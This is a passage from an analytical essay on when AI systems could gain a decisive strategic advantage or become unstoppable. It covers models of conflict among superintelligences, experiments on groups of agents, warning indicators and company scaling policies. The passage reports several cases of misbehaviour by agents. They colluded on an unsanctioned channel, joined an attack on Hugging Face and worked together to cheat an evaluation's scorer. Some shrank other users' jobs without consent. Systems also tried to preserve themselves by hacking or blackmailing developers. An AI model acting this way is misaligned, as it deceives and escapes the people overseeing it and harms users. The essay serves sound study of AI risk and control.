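Jedlička is probably right that the decline would not be smooth, but people could resist fiercely and still lose. Christiano's account includes popular movements for reform and countries that slow AI down, and neither is enough. Past protesters could strike, but strikes work only while somebody needs the strikers' labor. Upheaval might also be the shock that sets off a correlated automation failure. Jedlička's argument gives us reason to doubt that people would lose control quietly, but much less reason to think they would win an open struggle. They would have a much better chance if they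 acted before they depended on the systems they oppose.

### The case for several superintelligences

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many superintelligences are likely to shape the future and how many would be best for humans. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share humanity's values. The others might still find humans useful as coalition members, much as small states influence world politics through their alliances.

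This argument depends on the systems turning out differently. If ten systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65 percent. If similar training had given them all the same faults, that chance could be as low as 10 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that a long war among many superintelligences could kill humans as bystanders. They still tentatively prefer several superintelligences to one, and most of their paper examines whether several would survive.

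Their basic model has two AI systems. The first to become capable attacks the second, which tries to defend itself. Four lengths of time describe the contest:

- *Takeoff time* runs from when a system comes into existence until it is acting freely and is able to plan an attack or a defense. It is the same for both.
- *Lag time* is how much later the second system begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* is how long the first system needs to prepare and carry out its attack.
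- *Defense time* is how long the second system needs to prepare its defense.

The first system wins if its attack takes less time than the lag and the second system's defense combined. If an attack takes ten days and a defense takes four, the second system survives a lag of five days but not seven. Raschka gave a lag of 93 days for the best open-weight model. With that lag and the same four-day defense, the first system would win with any attack that took less than 97 days.

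Takeoff time doesn't affect the result, since it is the same for both systems. This contradicts Bostrom, who thought that a leader could pull far ahead if takeoff sped up partway through. The disagreement comes from the model's assumption that a completed defense stops every attack, however powerful the attacker has become.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. In one of their examples, if someone expects the lag to last months and both attack and defense to take days, the chance that only one system survives is at least 92 percent. In another, the average lag is 15 units of time, the average attack 30 and the average defense 3, and the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. They lean towards thinking that attacks will be quicker than defenses and that lags will be long, so the outcome they consider safer may not be the more likely one.

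In the next version of the model, the systems decide whether to attack. Suppose a system values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It attacks only if its chance of winning is above 50 percent. If it instead values a failed attack at 45, it attacks whenever its chance is above about 9 percent. Making failure worse for the attacker, for instance by cutting off trade with it, could therefore help to keep the peace.

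Attacks also become less attractive when no system knows whether it is ahead, because a system that prepares an attack instead of a defense may be destroyed by a rival that moves sooner. Having more rivals also discourages attacks, because an attacker would have to defeat them all, just as a state seeking world domination would have to disarm every other nuclear power.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not conclude that the world should build as many superintelligences as possible, because more projects would make it harder for humanity to refrain from creating dangerous AI, or to find and disable it. They have more confidence in measures that would also protect people directly, such as software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws.

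Their model is about how to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, because it deals with whether one AI could disable the rest. They don't think it suits a conflict between AI and humans. Whether people keep any control after the AI systems have stopped threatening one another is a separate question.

### Balance or bargain?

The model assumes that the systems do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this with Fearon's argument that rational opponents may fight if they hide their strength from each other or cannot trust each other's promises. A weaker system has little reason to make concessions to a stronger one that could attack it later anyway. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that large gains from trade might make an agreement last, which would help several systems survive.

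An agreement like that could be bad for humans. In Critch's flash economy, the three largest automated organizations avoid a war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors. Each fortifies its own sector against the other two, so none of them can dominate the world. Humanity still dies out because no part of the agreement protects it.

To be included in such a bargain, people would need something to offer or withhold, such as their labor, chip factories, or AI systems that obey them. Small states influence larger ones because they have votes, ports, soldiers or raw materials. If a machine economy no longer needed humans, they would be like a small state with none of these. The argument for several superintelligences is therefore most convincing while AI still depends on people, or if some of the systems value human welfare for its own sake. If neither is true, humans could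 be worse off when the systems are at peace than when they are rivals.

### When do many systems count as one actor?

If AI systems bargained successfully enough, they might jointly gain a decisive strategic advantage. Critch and Krueger face a similar problem with human institutions, which they treat as single parties when the members agree enough, and are organized well enough, for an AI system to deal with the institution as if it were one person. They don't specify exactly when an institution meets this condition.

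A group of AI systems should count as one actor if its members can agree on a plan and keep to it even when one of them could gain by breaking away. To dominate the world, they would also have to stay united after winning, when they would have gains to divide. An alliance might overthrow human governments and then break up, in which case people would have lost control even though no lasting ruler had replaced them.

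Systems can also behave alike without coordinating, as in a correlated automation failure. Systems that failed this way would not have a decisive strategic advantage, however much damage they did, because they could not govern anything as a group.

### Evidence from groups of AI agents

AI agents have already coordinated without permission. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it.

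The incident shows that keeping agents in separate environments may not keep them apart. It is weaker evidence about whether rival AI systems would form an alliance, because these agents worked for the same company and were taking the same evaluation, so they had an obvious common interest and little to divide. The investigation was also short. According to beSpacific's 2026 repost of the METR report, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity.

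Agents that serve different people have coordinated much less well. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested up to five leading models in 77 scenarios where several users had to share a computing budget (25 scenarios), a clinic's calendar (24), a group order or booking (25), or a queue of software changes waiting for release (3). They compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for two Claude models when the team's agents could message one another. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out. The others are percentages of the best possible result.

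| Shared resource | Opus 5: one agent / team | Sonnet 5: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Queue of software changes | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

With the group orders and bookings, the single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Larger teams often stalled. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

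These results support Critch's point that a group can do badly even when each member tries to help its own user. They also suggest that today's agents would have trouble running the world together. But this trouble is not a dependable safeguard, because Paliskara and colleagues greatly improved the teams with simple changes. Clearer instructions raised success at the clinic to 95 percent for Opus 5 and 92 percent for Sonnet 5, well above what a single agent achieved without those instructions. Adding a leader helped teams of every size share the computing budget. A change that makes a group more useful to its users may also make it more like a single actor.

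Other experiments show how agents can act alike without a plan. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning shifted together, which made the group's journeys longer. Of 240 human participants, 129 had average journeys of under an hour, but no agent did. The effect was strongest in one family of models, though two others moved in the same direction. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources. They did this better when each agent received a different random number than when the whole group received the same one.

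Christiano's correlated automation failure would be this kind of behavior on a far larger scale. The experiments make it more plausible that many systems could go wrong together, but they involved small tasks with no lasting consequences, and their agents owned nothing and could not make binding agreements. We cannot infer from them whether future systems that controlled factories and armies would protect people from other AI systems or make agreements with those systems that excluded people.

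## Can either threshold be measured, and who uses them?

Nobody can measure a decisive strategic advantage or prepotence by testing an AI system alone, because both also depend on who would oppose it. People can watch for signs such as a growing lead or a failing off switch, but each sign may give a false alarm or come too late. AI companies mostly define their own thresholds by what their models can do, which is easier to test but is weaker evidence of who holds power.

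### Thresholds that move

An AI can cross either threshold without changing. Suppose a country has 60 units of power, its rivals have 40, and a side needs twice its opponents' power to prevail. The country needs 80, so it has no decisive strategic advantage. If an economic collapse cuts its rivals to 30, its 60 units are enough and it gains the advantage. If they recover, it loses the advantage. Tests of the country's AI would not detect either change.

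Prepotence depends in the same way on humanity's strength, as in Critch and Krueger's case of an AI that becomes deadly after a conflict has weakened people. A war would be obvious, but Critch and Krueger also describe *human enfeeblement*, in which people slowly become weaker, physically or mentally, because machines do so much for them. They suggest tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, social skills and physical health. But most research on how technology affects such abilities is observational, so it would be hard to tell whether AI was causing a decline.

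Any finding that people can stop an AI should therefore have an expiry date. Evaluators would need to check again after a war, or after a power company dismissed the last staff who could run the grid by hand, even if nobody had updated the AI.

### Unrecognized prepotence

Critch and Krueger treat the failure to recognize prepotence as a risk in its own right. Developers might deploy a prepotent system because they never tested for prepotence, or because they tested and wrongly concluded that the system wasn't prepotent. They might also deploy a system that becomes prepotent later. In that case, they may lack information about how it is interacting with the world, ignore the information they have, or study it closely and still fail to predict the outcome.

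An AI might hide its abilities as part of a plan, but abilities can also go undetected without one. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate systems have a dangerous ability, and a test catches nine of them. The developers discard those nine and keep the other 91, one of which is dangerous. If they build the next generation from that system, its successors may inherit whatever made the ability hard to detect.

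Developers who underestimate a system's power are also likely to overestimate its safety, because they will have chosen precautions for a weaker system. For example, their off switch may work only while the AI stays on their own computers.

Critch and Krueger want a rigorous scientific theory for recognizing when a system is prepotent or might become so. The theory would also have to cover publicly available algorithms and hardware that become dangerous only in combination. Critch and Krueger compare the accumulation of these components to pollution.

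### Indicators

Without such a theory, people have to rely on indirect signs.

| Threshold | Indicator | What it misses | More likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive strategic advantage | Gap in capability between the leader and its rivals | Unreleased models, and whether the leader can turn its lead into power | False alarm |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Share of the world's computing power | Secret data centers, and what the owner uses the computers for | False alarm |
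| Decisive strategic advantage | AI-designed weapons and defenses in service | Secret programs, and cyberweapons that need no factories | Late alarm |
| Prepotence | People's ability to shut systems down | Hidden copies, and systems that cooperate only during drills | Late alarm |
| Prepotence | Dependence on AI in essential services | Whether people could still stop the AI at a terrible cost | False alarm |
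| Prepotence | AI's ability to maintain its own supply chain | A takeover that still relies on human workers | Late alarm |

Military conversion is the closest of these to what a decisive strategic advantage means. Amadori and colleagues list capabilities that might turn a lead in AI into dominance, including new weapons of mass destruction, defenses against them, coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that could completely disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. A lack of visible new weapons is only partly reassuring, because rivals would probably notice thousands of new missile interceptors but might not notice a cyberweapon until someone used it.

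People could run drills to test whether they can shut AI down. A city, for example, might switch off its AI systems for a day and record which services failed. But switching off one city's systems is much easier than switching off the whole world's, and an AI that cooperates in a drill might still resist a real shutdown. Amadori and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic and Palisade Research in which AI systems tried to preserve themselves by hacking or by blackmailing their developers, but were not capable enough to succeed. These tests show how a system might behave when threatened, but prepotence depends on whether its resistance would work.

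Amadori and colleagues also warn that AI might become so embedded in infrastructure that people are "hesitant or unable" to shut it down. Only inability counts towards prepotence, but a government could estimate both hesitation and inability by asking how long each service could run without AI and how long people would need to take over. If a hospital system could manage for two weeks without AI but its staff needed six weeks to take over, officials would be very reluctant to shut the AI down.

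In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes a supply-chain milestone that she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. AI would reach it if AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips from it, and find substitutes when materials ran short. In early 2026, Cotra thought AI might reach this milestone within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

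The milestone depends on what AI systems do as well as what they could do. An AI that is clever enough to run a power station is not self-sufficient if humans still do the repairs and there are no robots to replace them. Cotra counts this as a strength, because she expects companies to automate the AI supply chain within a couple of years of being able to. But she also expects a period in which people still do a few jobs and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

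Cotra considered a more direct question, whether AI systems could take over the world if they all worked together. She found it more confusing, partly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. But she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before introducing safeguards, since AI might take over while it still needed human workers. She suggests identifying the steps a misaligned AI would take towards self-sufficiency and watching for them.

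Self-sufficiency does not guarantee prepotence either, because a united humanity might still be able to bomb the machines' power stations.

### False alarms and late alarms

People who watch for a decisive strategic advantage are likely to raise false alarms. A lead in AI becomes visible long before anyone knows whether it can bring world domination, and rivals have reason to fear that it can. Suppose one apparent lead in 100 would become a decisive strategic advantage, and an indicator flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 leads, it would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag 99, so only one alarm in 12 would be right, which might justify an inspection but not a missile strike.

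The greater danger with using prepotence as a threshold is that warnings will come late. A united humanity looks capable of stopping almost anything, so officials who watched only for prepotence might see nothing wrong while divided governments lost control in practice. Prepotence can be confirmed conclusively only by trying to stop the AI and failing.

Fear of raising false alarms can also delay warnings. Critch and Krueger warn that raising too many unreasonable concerns could make people stop listening. They cite research suggesting that climate scientists may have understated risks to avoid seeming alarmist. AI researchers who worry about their reputations might do the same.

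### Who expects which threshold?

Amadori and colleagues sorted experts' published statements into three "doctrines":

- **Dominance.** The first actor to build superintelligence will keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage.
- **Extinction.** People will lose control of superintelligence, and humanity will die out or permanently lose its power.
- **Replacement.** AI will take over some or most human work, but it will not let one country conquer the rest or bring civilization to an end.

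The extinction doctrine comes close to describing prepotence, because its supporters think nobody could regain control of such an AI or change its goals. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to cross neither threshold, though they disagree about whether it will automate a few jobs or nearly all of them.

Supporters of both the dominance and extinction doctrines expect superintelligence soon and think it could escape human control unless researchers find a way to align it. They disagree mainly about whether researchers will do so in time.

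The same person can therefore appear under both thresholds. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's view that a temporary lead in AI might become a durable advantage, and list his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of doom, which includes deliberate misuse. They also quote Hendrycks on how one nation with superintelligence might overwhelm the others, yet he put the chance of doom at 80 percent in 2023. For such experts, the choice between the two thresholds depends more on whether they expect alignment to work than on how powerful they expect AI to become.

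The survey shows where experts disagree, but it is not a poll, so we can't infer from it how many of them hold each view.

### Better than the best groups of humans

An online essay, *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, proposes a different milestone, "strategically superhuman AI agents", which would be better than "the best groups of humans" at strategic action in the real world. They would need to predict how people and organizations behave, persuade and build coalitions, and carry out plans lasting years, as the best chief executives, military officers and statesmen do. They would not need every human skill, because an AI that was bad at solving Rubik's Cubes, for example, could pay someone to solve them.

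According to the essay, humanity will have lost on the day someone creates such an agent without giving it goals compatible with human interests or effectively limiting its capabilities. People might survive for some time afterwards, but they would have little influence over events.

This milestone compares an AI with the best single group, which is a weaker opponent than everyone else combined, the comparison used by the other two thresholds. No government or company today can dominate everyone else, so an AI slightly better than the best of them probably could not either. The milestone would therefore often come before a decisive strategic advantage, which makes it a useful warning but poor evidence that a takeover is about to succeed.

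The agent's resources matter too. One commenter imagined a small agent that had little money and ran on a laptop, and doubted that humanity would have lost. The author agreed that such an agent would not qualify, because it could not act on its plans. The commenter accepted that an AI with better strategy than humans and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

Another commenter pointed out that the threshold rises if people use AI to improve their own strategy, so AI might become extremely powerful without ever overtaking the best groups of humans. The author accepted that this could happen in principle but did not put much hope in it, because AI systems could copy most of the improvements. Brain implants and genetically enhanced children might be exceptions.

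### What companies and the EU measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains four thresholds:

| Threshold | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Whether AI could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Whether AI could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need |
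| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | How much people rely on the AI, what it can access, and its capacity for independent action and deception |
| Automated research | Whether AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress |

The threshold for misaligned AI is the closest to prepotence, because it concerns sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. It also accounts for people's reliance on AI. But an AI could meet this threshold without being able to resist a united humanity, or even its own developers once they noticed the sabotage.

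The threshold for automated research is closer to a decisive strategic advantage. One of Anthropic's reasons for including it is that fast progress could disrupt "the global balance of power". But the company measures the pace of AI progress, not that balance. It compares this pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grew threefold in a year, the combined gain would be ninefold. At twice that pace, the gain in a year would be 81-fold.

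If every developer doubled its pace at once, they could all meet this standard without any gaining a lead. A company already far ahead could also gain a decisive strategic advantage without speeding up.

Rivals matter more to what Anthropic does after crossing the threshold. If Anthropic has a model that crosses it, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Rivals are close in late 2026, so the condition of having a lead could be hard to meet.

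*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic had implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, but dropped this implied commitment in February 2026. The company argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also acknowledged that under the old policy, crossing a threshold could have such serious consequences for the company that it had an incentive not to declare it.

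Such declarations can be hard to make. Under Anthropic's old policy, one threshold was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its latest model could not, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Williams and Freund think it is better to be honest about such limits than to retain promises that a company will not follow, though they worry that competitors will weaken their own policies too.

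Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also based its thresholds on what a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them, modify them or shut them down.

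The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is closer to prepotence than any test of skill is, but it is a lower threshold, because a company might lose control of a model that governments acting together could still stop.

The essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, and that nobody would have reason to act just because a company announced it had built artificial general intelligence. This objection is strongest against thresholds based only on an AI's abilities, because the effects of an ability depend on how people use it and who can resist. The definitions of decisive strategic advantage and prepotence take resistance into account, which avoids this problem but also makes these thresholds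 much harder to measure.

### Anthropic's November 2026 announcement

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one concerned a single model, while the later one concerned where the company's research is heading.

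Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for its planned stock offering. In the first version, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. Benchmarks always lag behind research because they measure finished models. Anthropic's rule allows it to act on an acceleration it expects as well as one it has seen, which reduces the risk of responding too late.

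The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot easily check an expectation. Even past acceleration was hard to judge. Anthropic reported in August that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two, and according to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its wider assessment had several plausible interpretations. The redactions included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence outsiders would need to judge the November announcement.

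Meeting the threshold doesn't mean that Anthropic has a decisive strategic advantage or that its AI is prepotent. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold.

In the same filing, Anthropic warned that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, parts of that work may become difficult for any group of humans to understand and control. Its threshold does not measure this, but its policy calls for an "eyes on everything" system that would record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for threats, including suspicious behavior by AI systems. These records could help people notice that they were losing control inside the company, as long as the AI searching them was not hiding that loss of control.
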